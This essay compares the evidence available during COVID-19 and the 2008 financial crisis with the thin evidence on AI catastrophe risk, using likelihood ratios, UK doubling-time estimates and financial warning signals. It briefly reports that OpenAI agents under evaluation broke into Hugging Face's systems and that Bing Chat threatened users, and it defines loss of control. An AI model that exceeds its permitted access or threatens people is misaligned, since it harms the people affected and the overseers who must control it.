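# Evidence available to decision-makers in past crises and in AI risk

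## What is being compared, and what counts as evidence?

Governments and companies often have to act on a danger before anyone knows how large it is. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, health ministers had counts of cases and deaths, and the record of earlier epidemics. When mortgage losses spread through the banks in 2007 and 2008, central bankers had market prices, balance sheets and a long history of bank failures. They used this evidence with mixed success, and the damage was still enormous. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, puts the pandemic's official toll at more than 7 million deaths and the financial crisis's toll at more than $2 trillion in lost asset values.

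Artificial intelligence may pose a danger on a larger scale than past crises did, and the ministers, regulators and heads of AI companies who have to deal with it may have much less evidence to go on. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count, and nobody publishes a daily measure of how close the world is to the first one.

There is a decent case that this difference in evidence makes mistakes in collective reasoning more important, and a decent case that it makes them less important. A government that misjudged COVID-19 in February 2020 found out within weeks, from its own hospitals, and could change course after terrible but limited harm. If AI offers no such correction, a misjudgement may stand until nobody can repair it, which would make judging well at the outset very important. But where the evidence is thin enough, a careful committee's guesses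 may be about as good as a careless one's. In 2020, during the first months of the pandemic, AI safety researchers were already arguing over what the handling of COVID-19 implied for AI.

People who agree that the evidence is thin can draw opposite conclusions from it. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, expects the basic disputes about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim the figure is precise, and wants development paused now. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers at Princeton, think estimating such a probability is meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They advise policymakers not to act on speculative estimates. *Pitfalls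 of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes them as members of a broad camp that wants stronger evidence before governments commit themselves.

An epistemic failure is a failure to gather, share or correctly weigh the available evidence, or to choose sensibly under uncertainty. Irving's complaint is mostly about choosing under uncertainty. He doubts that more debate will settle the facts in time, and he thinks people can still decide well or badly while the facts are unsettled.

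### The AI risks in question

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and operating a computer, while a narrow system does one job, such as ranking search results. This usage follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed.

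Misuse and loss of control are the two routes to catastrophe that matter most for the comparison. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, such as criminals who have a model write their attack code. Governments worry more about a group getting a model's help with a biological weapon. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and regaining it is very hard or impossible, which can happen without any malicious person involved.

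The evidence is stronger for some AI risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on cybersecurity as robust, whereas researchers studying risks that depend on future capabilities rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. A wave of AI-assisted hacking resembles an epidemic in some ways, since victims report it and investigators can count the reports. Investigators have no such reports to count for loss of control on a catastrophic scale. Policymakers considering that risk face most sharply what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late.

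### Feedback, precedents, base rates and signals

Four terms will do most of the work, and a household worried about its pipes in a hard frost can illustrate all of them.

Observable feedback means measurements that arrive during a crisis and show whether it is growing and whether a response is working. For example, if a pipe has burst, the water meter keeps turning even when every tap is shut, and it stops once someone closes the right valve.

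A precedent is an earlier event similar enough to inform expectations, such as a burst pipe last winter in the identical house next door. With several precedents, people can estimate a base rate, which is how often that kind of event has occurred. If 3 of the 60 houses on a street have a burst pipe in a typical hard winter, the base rate is 1 in 20, and a household there can start from that number before inspecting its own plumbing.

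An unambiguous signal is an observation that is much more likely if the danger is real than if it is not, and informed people on both sides agree that this is so. Water pouring through the kitchen ceiling is an unambiguous signal of a leak, but a damp patch is ambiguous because the tenant attributes it to a leak and the landlord to condensation.

AI catastrophes have no base rate, but people can still quantify the risk. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Such prices depend heavily on which scenarios the insurer chooses, though, and are hard to check without past claims.

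### How far a signal should move a judgement

The pouring water is stronger evidence of danger than the damp patch, and a likelihood ratio measures how strong each is. The ratio is the probability of the observation if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not real.

Suppose a smoke alarm sounds in 90% of fires. It also sounds in 30% of non-fires, here meaning evenings when somebody smells smoke and the cause is only burnt toast. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives

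odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × 3.

Suppose that of 100 smoky evenings, 10 involve a fire and 90 involve only toast, so the odds of fire are 1 to 9. The alarm sounds on 9 of the 10 evenings with a fire and on 27 of the 90 without one. When it sounds, the odds of fire are therefore 9 to 27, or 1 to 3. The alarm has tripled the odds and raised the probability of fire from 10% to 25%, but toast is still the more likely explanation. Going outside is sensible anyway, because a needless walk in the cold is a tiny harm compared with what a fire can do.

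Silence is also evidence. This alarm stays silent in 10% of fires and 70% of non-fires, so silence divides the odds of fire by seven and brings the probability below 2%. This is only true because the alarm usually works. If the battery were dead, the alarm would be silent whether or not there was a fire, so the ratio would be 1 and silence would not change the odds. Similarly, anyone who takes comfort from the absence of an AI catastrophe so far needs some reason to think that one would have been more likely by now if AI were dangerous.

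Casper and colleagues give the space shuttle Challenger as an example of misplaced comfort. It had nine successful launches before the 1986 launch that ended in an explosion, and they count that record among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings. Nine successful launches are weaker evidence of safety than they look. The probability of nine successes in a row was about 39% (0.9⁹) if the chance of disaster was 1 in 10 per launch, and about 99% if it was 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio in favour of the much safer shuttle is therefore only about 2.6, a little less than the toast-prone alarm provides for a fire.

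This arithmetic assumes that people agree on the inputs. If the landlord believes that the alarm goes off on 90% of toast evenings too, the landlord's ratio is 1, and hearing the alarm won't change the landlord's mind, however long it rings. The tenant and landlord could settle their disagreement by keeping a log for a year. With AI catastrophe there is nothing to log, so the definition of an unambiguous signal requires that both sides accept it.

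### An analogy in public use

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, compared a recent AI incident with the warning signs before four past disasters. That summer, a group of OpenAI's agents under evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had taken several days to realise that its own agents were responsible. The earlier signs were the intelligence reports before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the engineers' warnings before the Challenger launch, the bad mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis and the tsunami studies before the Fukushima meltdown of 2011. In each case, she argued, institutions discounted the signs because acting before the danger was certain seemed costly or alarmist. She proposed a federal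 council that would meet weekly to piece together weak signals and report to one accountable White House official.

She may well be right about AI, but the list can't show it because every entry is a disaster. The list supports the claim that warnings usually come before disasters, which corresponds to the alarm's 90%. A likelihood ratio also needs a number corresponding to the 30%, and the list leaves out the warnings that came to nothing.

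CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, does the reverse and lists only false alarms. It presents fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. The examples include a 1964 announcement of an age of famine, a claim from the early 1970s that the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and a pundit's statement in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time. The pandemic forecast may not belong on the list. The commentary compares it with a COVID-19 toll of 7 million, which is close to the official count, but Chatham House reports estimates of total excess deaths ranging from 19.2 million to 36.3 million, which would make the forecast about right in scale.

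A useful base rate would require a list of serious warnings compiled before anyone knew how they turned out. Neither side offers one, and both cite the Covid pandemic. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) likened the present to February 2020, when people who stockpiled supplies looked like cranks and the world changed about three weeks later. Lind (2026) argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that the pandemic is a warning against panic and rushed regulation, and that existing laws, with modifications, are adequate for AI. A minister who accepts Shumer's version will prepare for an emergency, while one who accepts Lind's will leave most of the work to the courts and existing regulators.

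### Why a response comes late

Governments sometimes react slowly to a danger because they reason badly, as critics tend to conclude. In other cases, the evidence may not have existed at the time, or officials may have understood the evidence and done nothing.

Misreading available evidence is clearly an epistemic failure. The engineers who took nine launches as proof of safety made this mistake, and US agencies made it in a more scattered way before September 2001. In the Oman Observer, Easterly describes a memo about an "inordinate number" of people of interest at Arizona flight schools, word that two known Al Qaeda operatives had entered the country, and a stream of classified reports of an imminent plot. Nobody combined this evidence in time, which is as much an epistemic failure as misunderstanding any one piece of it.

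Missing evidence is harder to judge. Nobody deserves blame for ignoring a measurement that no one could have taken, but quite often someone could have taken it, and then its absence is an epistemic failure too. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) warns that AI companies may lack the monitoring to notice dangerous behaviour in their own models, and that policymakers often learn of serious incidents only when companies choose to report them. Casper and colleagues describe an older case from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing, became aggressive and threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched it and never published a report on what had gone wrong. They conclude that governments that insist on strong evidence before they regulate can end up blocking the rules that would produce it. This is a good argument for disclosure requirements,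 which are cheap and generate information, but a much weaker one for an expensive measure such as a pause in development.

The remaining case is evidence that people understood but did not act on. The cause is usually will, interest or power. For example, a minister may fear the voters, or a regulator may lack legal authority. Better evidence would not have helped much in such cases. The exception is a decision-maker who accepts that the danger is probable but still demands certainty before acting. This failure is epistemic because it is a failure to choose sensibly under uncertainty.

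It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a demand for certainty is sincere or a way to delay action. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who, testifying on tobacco in 1965, told the US Congress that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". A witness who sincerely held to that standard was reasoning badly. But Casper and colleagues also document that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such demands to delay regulation, and an executive who knows the risk and calls for more research is not making an error of reasoning.

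One disaster can involve several of these failures at once, because different people hold different evidence. Before the Challenger launch, engineers at a NASA contractor understood that cold weather could compromise the shuttle's O-ring seals, but the launch went ahead. Diagnoses of the AI case also vary, even from the same person. In her newspaper piece, Easterly blamed a failure of imagination. In *Guardrails Aren't Optional*, a post about the Hugging Face break-in, she suggested that the greatest risk may now be a failure to act on what people already imagine and increasingly know from experience. A council that assembles weak signals would help with a failure of imagination, but if the problem is inaction, it will also need someone with the authority and willingness to act on what it finds.

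## How clear was the evidence early in the COVID-19 pandemic?

A pandemic seems easier to act on than other dangers because infected people fall ill, the sickest go to hospital, and someone counts them. If those counts were prompt and easy to read in early 2020, the governments that did badly have little excuse. The United Kingdom is a good place to check, because a public inquiry has since published minutes and witness statements covering the weeks before the lockdown of 23 March.

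The evidence was uneven. By the start of March, ministers' advisers had good reason to fear hundreds of thousands of deaths. But until the middle of the month, they had a poor idea of how many people in the country already had the virus, and so of how much time was left to act.

### The size of the threat

Neil Ferguson's modelling group at Imperial College London began work on the outbreak on 13 January. On 28 January he told a government advisory group that cases in China seemed to be doubling every three to four days, though delays in confirming them made it hard to be sure. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023) gave the inquiry a long account of these weeks, with dates. Ferguson was a participant with a reputation to defend, but he submitted the emails along with his statement.

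By 3 March, the secretariat of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the panel of scientists that advised UK ministers, had set out its working assumptions in *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions* (2020). In the worst case for which the government was planning, the virus would infect 80% of the population, or 52.5 million people, and kill 1% of those infected, or about 520,000 people. The risk of death rose with age, from 0.01% of infected children under 10 to almost 9% of infected people over 80. The secretariat also assumed that cases would double every 4.6 days.

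Ferguson says he kept telling officials that the 1% figure was likely and not just a worst case. On 10 March he asked the Downing Street staff at a SAGE meeting whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like.

Some of the government's critics agree that the basic facts about severity were available. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) argues that officials exaggerated the danger to the young and healthy, and rejects the excuse that nobody knew the risk factors at the start. Chinese doctors had published clinical studies from late January onwards, and an outbreak on the cruise ship Diamond Princess helped show how risk varied with age. People who disagree bitterly about lockdown therefore accept much the same evidence on who was likely to die, which makes that evidence close to an unambiguous signal.

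The evidence that the virus had spread beyond China was also strong, but the secretariat was slow to accept it. In its document of 3 March, it still reported no definitive evidence of a sustained outbreak outside China, more than a week after Italy had begun to quarantine infected towns.

Past pandemics provided less specific evidence. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, about four in a century, which implies roughly a 4% chance in any given year. Only the first killed tens of millions, so the base rate for a catastrophe on that scale is nearer 1% a year and rests on a single case. British planners' standing assumption for pandemic influenza was 820,000 excess deaths. Base rates like these are a good reason to stockpile equipment in an ordinary year, but they are little help in judging whether a particular outbreak will become a pandemic. For the outbreak in Wuhan, the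 reports from China were much better evidence from late January.

### Eight cases, all from overseas

On 11 February SAGE noted that the UK had eight confirmed cases, all infected abroad. Officials reserved tests for people who had recently visited a high-risk area or had met a confirmed case, so somebody who caught the virus from a stranger in the UK would not have qualified. SAGE would therefore probably have recorded much the same thing whether or not the virus was spreading in the UK. Ferguson thought the statement was true by construction and risked complacency.

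Ten days later he emailed Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, to say that governments "should not view absence of evidence as evidence of absence". He wanted the government to assume that the virus was already spreading in the UK until surveillance showed otherwise. On 25 February Public Health England, the agency then in charge of disease surveillance, began testing patients with no travel history in eight hospitals and some GP practices. It expected only about 300 samples in the first week. By 4 March even this limited testing had found four new cases with no link to travel.

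In *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2020) estimated that 86% of infections in China went unrecorded between 10 and 23 January, with a 95% interval of 82% to 90%. They used travel data to model the spread of infection between 375 cities and fitted the model to the 801 cases on record. In the model, people with unrecorded infections were about half as contagious as the others, but there were so many of them that reported cases fell by 79% when they were treated as not contagious. Infection rates among foreigners evacuated from Wuhan by air supported the estimate. Li and colleagues warned that the share could differ in countries with other testing practices, and their paper did not appear until 16 March.

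If officials detect a constant share of infections, such as one in seven, their case totals are far too low but grow at the true rate. The growth rate becomes misleading when that share changes. Li and colleagues estimated that China recorded 14% of infections before 23 January and 65% afterwards. An increase that large would multiply the case count more than fourfold even if the number of infections stayed the same.

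### How fast was it doubling?

On 12 March Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the public that the UK was maybe four weeks behind Italy. Kit Yates, in *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy*, reconstructed the calculation behind this estimate. On 14 March the UK reported 10 deaths and Italy 285, a gap of almost five doublings. SAGE's minutes of 18 March put the doubling time at five to seven days. Five doublings take about four weeks at six days each, but about two weeks at three days each. The UK reported 260 deaths on 28 March, two weeks after Italy reported 285.

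Yates, a mathematical biologist at the University of Bath, thinks the public case counts were enough to expose the mistake. The UK reported 64 new cases on 8 March and 342 on 14 March, so

doubling time = 6 days × ln 2 / ln(342/64) ≈ 2.5 days.

Over two weeks, cases that double every 2.5 days grow about 48-fold, whereas cases that double every 4.6 days, the figure in the planning assumptions, grow about 8-fold. Starting from 342 new cases a day, the first rate leads to more than 16,000 a day by 28 March and the second to about 2,800.

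A serious weakness of the calculation is that testing was expanding at the same time. Ferguson reports an average of 1,956 tests a day in the week to 8 March and 5,255 a day in the following week, a 2.7-fold increase. If 2.7 times as many tests found 2.7 times as many cases, testing would account for half of the growth in the case count, and infections would only have doubled in the six days. That surely overstates the effect of testing, because extra tests usually go to less obvious cases. Still, the public numbers are compatible with a doubling time of anywhere from 2.5 to about 6 days, which includes both Yates's estimate and SAGE's.

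Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, modellers based mainly in Manchester, addressed this objection in *UK covid-19 predictions*, written around 20 March. Hospital admissions and deaths across Europe were growing about as fast as confirmed cases, so they doubted that reporting errors mattered much. They estimated a doubling time of under three days and expected the National Health Service (NHS) to run out of capacity within ten days. But if Ferguson is right that the UK missed many or even most COVID deaths before 11 March, early death counts had a similar flaw. He trusts daily reports from English hospitals more, and these give a doubling time of about four days.

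| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| New cases on 8 and 14 March (Yates) | 2.5 days | 48-fold |
| Confirmed cases to 20 March (Pellis and colleagues) | 2.8 days | 33-fold |
| New hospital patients, 16 to 29 March (Ferguson) | 3.7 to 4.2 days | 14-fold to 10-fold |
| SAGE planning assumption, 3 March | 4.6 days | 8-fold |
| SAGE minutes, 18 March | 5 to 7 days | 7-fold to 4-fold |

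If the doubling time was four days, the epidemic was growing about 11-fold every two weeks. The Manchester figure then overestimates that growth by a factor of three, and a six-day doubling time underestimates it by a factor of two, so the people who raised the alarm were less accurate than those who didn't. I don't think this vindicates the official estimate much, because the errors had very different consequences. An official who believed the Manchester figure would have acted somewhat too early, while one who believed Vallance's would have expected to reach Italy's position in the second week of April.

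Yates adds that some groups on SAGE's modelling subcommittee had calculated shorter doubling times earlier but never persuaded the others. If so, part of the error was in the experts' own judgement, because they already had the better estimate and gave it too little weight.

### How the error came to light

*SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) records that, as of 13 March, data were reaching SAGE's modellers 5 to 7 days late and the UK probably had more cases than SAGE had thought. An epidemic that doubles every four days grows 2.4-fold to 3.4-fold in that time, so the lag alone would have made it look less than half its real size.

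The data were incomplete as well as late. Of the 745 cases on the list that modellers received that day, only 224 had any entry for travel history, which made it hard to tell imported infections from local ones. Ferguson says a handful of people at Public Health England were organising the data, working 18-hour days. He had sent some of his own staff to help on 12 March, and they came back describing chaos. Community testing ended on 13 March to free up tests for hospitals, which again changed what the case count measured.

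To get around the missing tests, Ferguson and John Edmunds, another modeller on SAGE, estimated infections from deaths. If 1% of infected people die, each death implies about 100 infections. Those people fell ill about two weeks before the death, and the modellers assumed that the epidemic had grown tenfold since then, so each death implied roughly 1,000 current infections. On this basis, SAGE said on 10 March that the UK might have 5,000 to 10,000 cases. Ferguson now considers even that a substantial underestimate, because it missed deaths that nobody had attributed to the virus.

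Systematic hospital data reached Ferguson's group on 16 March. The detailed case list of 6 March had included three hospital patients with no link to travel, and the 11 March list had included 16. On 21 March, English hospitals reported 2,156 COVID patients. Even if the epidemic had been doubling every three days, 16 patients would have become only about 160 by then. Ferguson concludes that the 11 March data had missed more than 90% of hospital cases and that the epidemic was about two weeks further along than those data indicated.

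The government acted quickly once the advisers understood this. It advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March, announced on 18 March that schools would close, and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. According to *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), the record of the 23 March meeting, the number of intensive care patients was doubling every three to four days, and London could exceed NHS capacity within ten days. Five days earlier, SAGE had been working with a doubling time of five to seven days.

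The government still could not tell whether the advice of 16 March was slowing the virus enough. A national survey showed that people had changed their behaviour significantly, and footfall at London's transport hubs had dropped by 80% to 90% over the weekend, but it had fallen less in shops and restaurants. People reached hospital about nine days after infection on average, so any effect on admissions would not appear until about 25 March. Given the forecasts for London, the government could hardly have waited that long.

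### What the delay cost

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in November 2025, concludes that the UK did "too little, too late". The Inquiry holds that lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and cites modelling in which the earlier start would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports this as a 48% reduction in first-wave deaths.

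The modelling comes from Ferguson's own institution. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) fitted a transmission model to data on deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, tests and antibodies, and used it to estimate how fast the virus was spreading at each date. When they simulated a lockdown one week earlier, first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). That interval implies between about 10,000 and 33,000 fewer deaths. With a lockdown one week later, deaths rose to 132,800.

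This method assumes, in effect, that people would have stayed at home as thoroughly on 16 March as they did a week later, after more alarming news. Its count also ends on 1 July. Knock and colleagues note that a smaller first wave could have led to a larger second one unless the autumn restrictions had also come earlier. The BBC stresses that the Inquiry makes no claim about the pandemic's total death toll.

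The estimate is lower than simple arithmetic suggests. If infections double every four days, locking down a week earlier means about 70% fewer infections when lockdown begins. The simulations in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown earlier, and gave 74% fewer confirmed cases and 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. The lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69.

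Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, complain that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Their criticism of the presentation is reasonable, because the Inquiry's summary gives the estimate of 23,000 without its uncertainty interval, and no one can check what would have happened.

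Simon Wood, an Edinburgh statistician, raised a more technical challenge early on. *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2020) used the dates of deaths to estimate when the victims had caught the virus. Fatal infections seemed to be declining before the full lockdown. The reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, seemed to have already dropped below 1, the level below which an epidemic shrinks. The Inquiry maintains that without the lockdown, transmission would have caused an unacceptable loss of life. If Wood is right, the compulsory order mattered less than the voluntary changes before it. That weakens the case for compulsion, but it does little to weaken the argument that delay caused harm, since the voluntary changes could also have come sooner.

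Wood and his later co-authors also question whether the restrictions were worth the cost. They suppose that all the measures together saved 3 million years of life, which they regard as an upper bound, and cost £1 trillion. That is over £300,000 per year of life, more than ten times what the NHS normally accepts for a new drug. This is a reasonable argument against long restrictions, but it is much weaker against early ones if starting a week sooner would have halved the time in lockdown.

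### Whether ministers could have known sooner

Even without good case counts, the planning assumptions of 3 March gave reason to act. In the worst case, 390,000 people would need invasive ventilation, and 18.6% of all cases would fall in the peak week. Multiplying the two gives over 70,000 new ventilator patients in that week, when the country had about 4,000 intensive care beds. Anyone with the document could have done this calculation. Yet Ferguson recalls that NHS England first said on the record on 13 March that hospitals could not cope under any of the scenarios SAGE had reviewed, and that it did so because he asked.

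Those scenarios all slowed the epidemic without stopping it, which was government policy at the time. Under that policy, restrictions can wait until nearer the peak. Ferguson did not push for the alternative, suppression, before 13 March. He thought that choosing a policy was not a scientist's job, and he doubted that a country could keep up such measures until a vaccine arrived. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, goes further and says the experts "advised us to do almost nothing", according to the BBC. Ministers had clear evidence of the danger but much less on whether suppression would work. Some came from China, where the outbreak had slowed sharply. Li and colleagues estimated that the reproduction number there fell from 2.4 to about 1 within weeks of the January restrictions, though they were unsure that the controls would hold.

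Better surveillance could have fixed much of the rest. Routine tests on hospital patients in February, whatever their travel history, would probably have removed most of the two-week error, and Ferguson had been asking for systematic surveillance since early that month. He had no definitive way to estimate how many people had been infected until the first antibody survey results in late April. But the nine-day delay between infection and admission is largely biological. If an epidemic doubles every four days, a minister watching hospital admissions sees it at about a fifth of its present size.

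## How clear was the evidence before and during the 2008 financial crisis?

In the autumn of 2008, central bankers could look up that morning's interest rates on loans between banks, whereas British ministers in March 2020 relied on hospital figures that reflected infections more than a week old. But the interbank rates became alarming only in August 2007, after lenders had already made most of the bad mortgages. From about 2002 to mid-2007, the evidence consisted of slow-moving statistics on debt and house prices, which could be mistaken for signs of prosperity.

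### House prices, debt and missed payments

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the official US inquiry, groups the explanations for the wave of mortgage defaults under lending standards, house prices and lost income. Anyone could follow house prices and household debt in published figures. A Federal Reserve study during the boom found that houses were much more expensive relative to rents than in the past. According to the Commission, economists struggled to explain the rise.

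The economy was also growing and unemployment was low, which was reassuring given the research of the time. *Crisis Risk and Risk Management* (Stulz, 2023) describes a 1998 study that found banking crises between 1980 and 1992 were more likely in countries with low growth, high inflation and high real interest rates. The United States had none of these conditions in 2005. The study also found some evidence that credit booms came before crises, but that was not its main result.

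Missed mortgage payments were a poor guide to bad lending while house prices were rising. In the double-trigger model, a common account of default, borrowers default when they lose income and their house is also worth less than the loan. As long as prices rise, a borrower who can't pay can sell the house and repay the lender. Delinquency rates were low in 2005, but they would have been low whether or not the loans were sound.

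*The ABX* (Fender and Scheicher, 2008) notes that even subprime loans, which went to borrowers with weak credit, benefited from the last of the house price rises if they were made in late 2005. Later loans did worse. By 2007 delinquencies were climbing steeply and analysts were projecting losses far larger than any before, but lenders had already made the loans.

### What followed earlier credit booms

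House prices and debt were more informative together than separately. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and counted 50 crises. An event counted as a crisis if lenders pulled short-term funding from banks in a panic, or if bank shares fell by more than 30% and many banks failed. A crisis began in about 4% of country-years (one country observed for one year).

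A country was in the household "red zone" if household debt and house prices had both grown unusually fast over the previous three years. Debt relative to GDP had to have risen by more than 7.6 percentage points, which was faster than in 80% of the country-years in the sample. Inflation-adjusted house prices had to have risen by more than about 13%, which was faster than in two-thirds of them. The business red zone applies the same percentile cutoffs to company debt and share prices. A looser "yellow zone" lowers both cutoffs.

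| Signal | Country-years with the signal | Followed by a crisis within three years | Crises preceded by the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household red zone | 114 | 42 (37%) | 21 of 44 |
| Business red zone | 75 | 34 (45%) | 20 of 50 |
| Both red zones | 19 | 15 (79%) | 7 of 44 |
| Either red zone | 170 | 61 (36%) | 32 of 50 |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 103 (20%) | 41 of 50 |

The probability of a crisis within three years was about 7% in normal times, when neither debt nor prices were growing fast, and about 12% across all country-years. In the household red zone it was 37%, which multiplies the odds by about 4.3 compared with all country-years. Most household red-zone years were still false alarms, and 18 of the 50 crises came without a red zone of either kind. The yellow zone preceded nine of those 18, but four out of five yellow-zone years were not followed by a crisis within three years.

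The United States was in the household red zone every year from 2002 to 2006. Because the crisis began in 2007, the readings for 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms under the three-year test. A regulator who had restricted mortgage lending in 2002 would have seen several years of rising house prices and no crisis. But Greenwood and colleagues estimated that the probability of an American crisis within three years rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006, after accounting for how many other countries were also overheating.

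A 37% chance of a crisis justifies acting if the crisis would cost far more than a false alarm. In their example, they assume that a crisis costs about 150% of a year's GDP and that a forceful early measure, such as making banks hold much more capital, prevents 30% of that loss, or 45% of a year's GDP. If no crisis was coming, the measure wastes 2% of GDP. At a 37% probability, the expected saving is about 17% of GDP and the expected waste is just over 1%. They admit that nobody has rigorous estimates of what such measures achieve, but even if the measure prevented only 3% of the loss, the expected saving would still slightly exceed the expected waste.

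### What a regulator could have known in 2005

The 37% figure was not available in 2005. Greenwood and colleagues established it after the crisis, using crisis chronologies that historians and economists published between 2011 and 2021 and a debt database that the International Monetary Fund released in 2018. According to Stulz, the consensus before 2008 was that the probability of a crisis changed little over time.

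However, a regulator could have come fairly close. When Greenwood and colleagues limited their analysis to data through 2000, the household red zone predicted crises better than it did in the full sample. When they classified each year using only the data available up to that year, the added probability of a crisis fell from 30 percentage points to 24, which is still large. In 2002, the year the United States entered the red zone, the economists Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe published evidence that rapid growth in credit and asset prices had predicted banking crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999.

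So most of the evidence existed, but people failed to put it together and understand the risk. The official inquiry went further, concluding in 2011 that there had been warning signs and that people had "ignored or discounted" them, as HousingWire reported. This conclusion is fair but incomplete, because similar signs had also appeared in many booms that ended without a crisis.

Market prices made the build-up of risk harder to see. Investors who sensed a rising risk of a crisis should have paid less for risky assets, but Stulz points out that high asset prices have historically made a crisis more likely. A regulator who relied on market prices in 2005 would therefore have been least concerned at about the time when concern was most needed.

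### Daily prices from August 2007

The acute phase began when the subprime losses spread to the market in which banks lend to one another. The best-known measure of strain in that market was the LIBOR-OIS spread, the difference between two interest rates. Three-month LIBOR was the rate at which banks borrowed from each other for three months without collateral. The overnight indexed swap (OIS) rate reflects the average overnight rate that traders expect over the same period, and it includes very little default risk. The spread is roughly the extra interest that banks charge for lending their cash for three months rather than overnight.

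In *The LIBOR-OIS Spread as a Summary Indicator*, Sengupta and Tam (2008) matched movements in the spread to the events of the crisis.

| Date | Spread in basis points | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2007 | about 10 | Calm markets |
| 14 September 2007 | 85 | Emergency funding for Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender |
| 6 December 2007 | 108 | Huge write-downs at large investment banks |
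| 17 March 2008 | 83 | Collapse of Bear Stearns, a US investment bank |
| 10 October 2008 | 365 | Aftermath of the failure of Lehman Brothers, a larger one |

On a three-month loan of $10 million, a premium of 10 basis points costs $2,500, while a premium of 365 basis points costs about $91,000. That difference is too large to be ordinary variation. The spread also reacted quickly, rising 19 basis points in a single trading day when Bear Stearns collapsed.

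The spread also gave officials feedback on their response. On 22 October 2008, after the Federal Reserve offered cash to mutual funds, it fell below 250 basis points for the first time since 30 September, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Credit Crisis Indicators* (Calculated Risk, 2008). Officials could see within days that conditions were easing, but it was harder to tell which measure was responsible, because the US government had also announced that month that it would put capital into the banks.

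The spread was much less useful as a forecast. It was lower when Bear Stearns collapsed in March than it had been in December, and its March level gave no sign that it would reach 365 in October.

Economists also disagreed about what the spread measured. Banks might have been hoarding cash because they feared running short themselves or because they feared that the borrowing bank would default. Central bank loans help with the first problem, while the second may require new capital. Taylor and Williams (2008), in *A Black Swan in the Money Market*, used daily prices from derivatives markets to test these explanations. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), they reported that fear of default was a key factor and that the Federal Reserve's new auctions of loans to banks should not be expected to reduce the spread.

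VoxEU published an objection to the explanation that lenders feared default. If they did, weak banks should have had to pay more than strong ones, yet the LIBOR rates of 16 reporting banks differed by only about 10 basis points. This evidence is weaker because the reported rates were not all honest. In 2012, British and American regulators fined Barclays for, among other things, submitting artificially low LIBOR rates during the crisis.

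### A price for subprime mortgages

A second set of prices, the ABX indices, tracked the mortgages themselves. Banks had pooled subprime loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. The lowest tranches absorb losses first and the AAA tranches absorb them last. Each index followed the cost of insuring one layer across 20 such pools. Fender and Scheicher give a simplified formula:

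price = 100 + present value of insurance premiums − present value of expected losses.

If traders expected 10 of the 20 tranches to be wiped out immediately, the price would be about 50.

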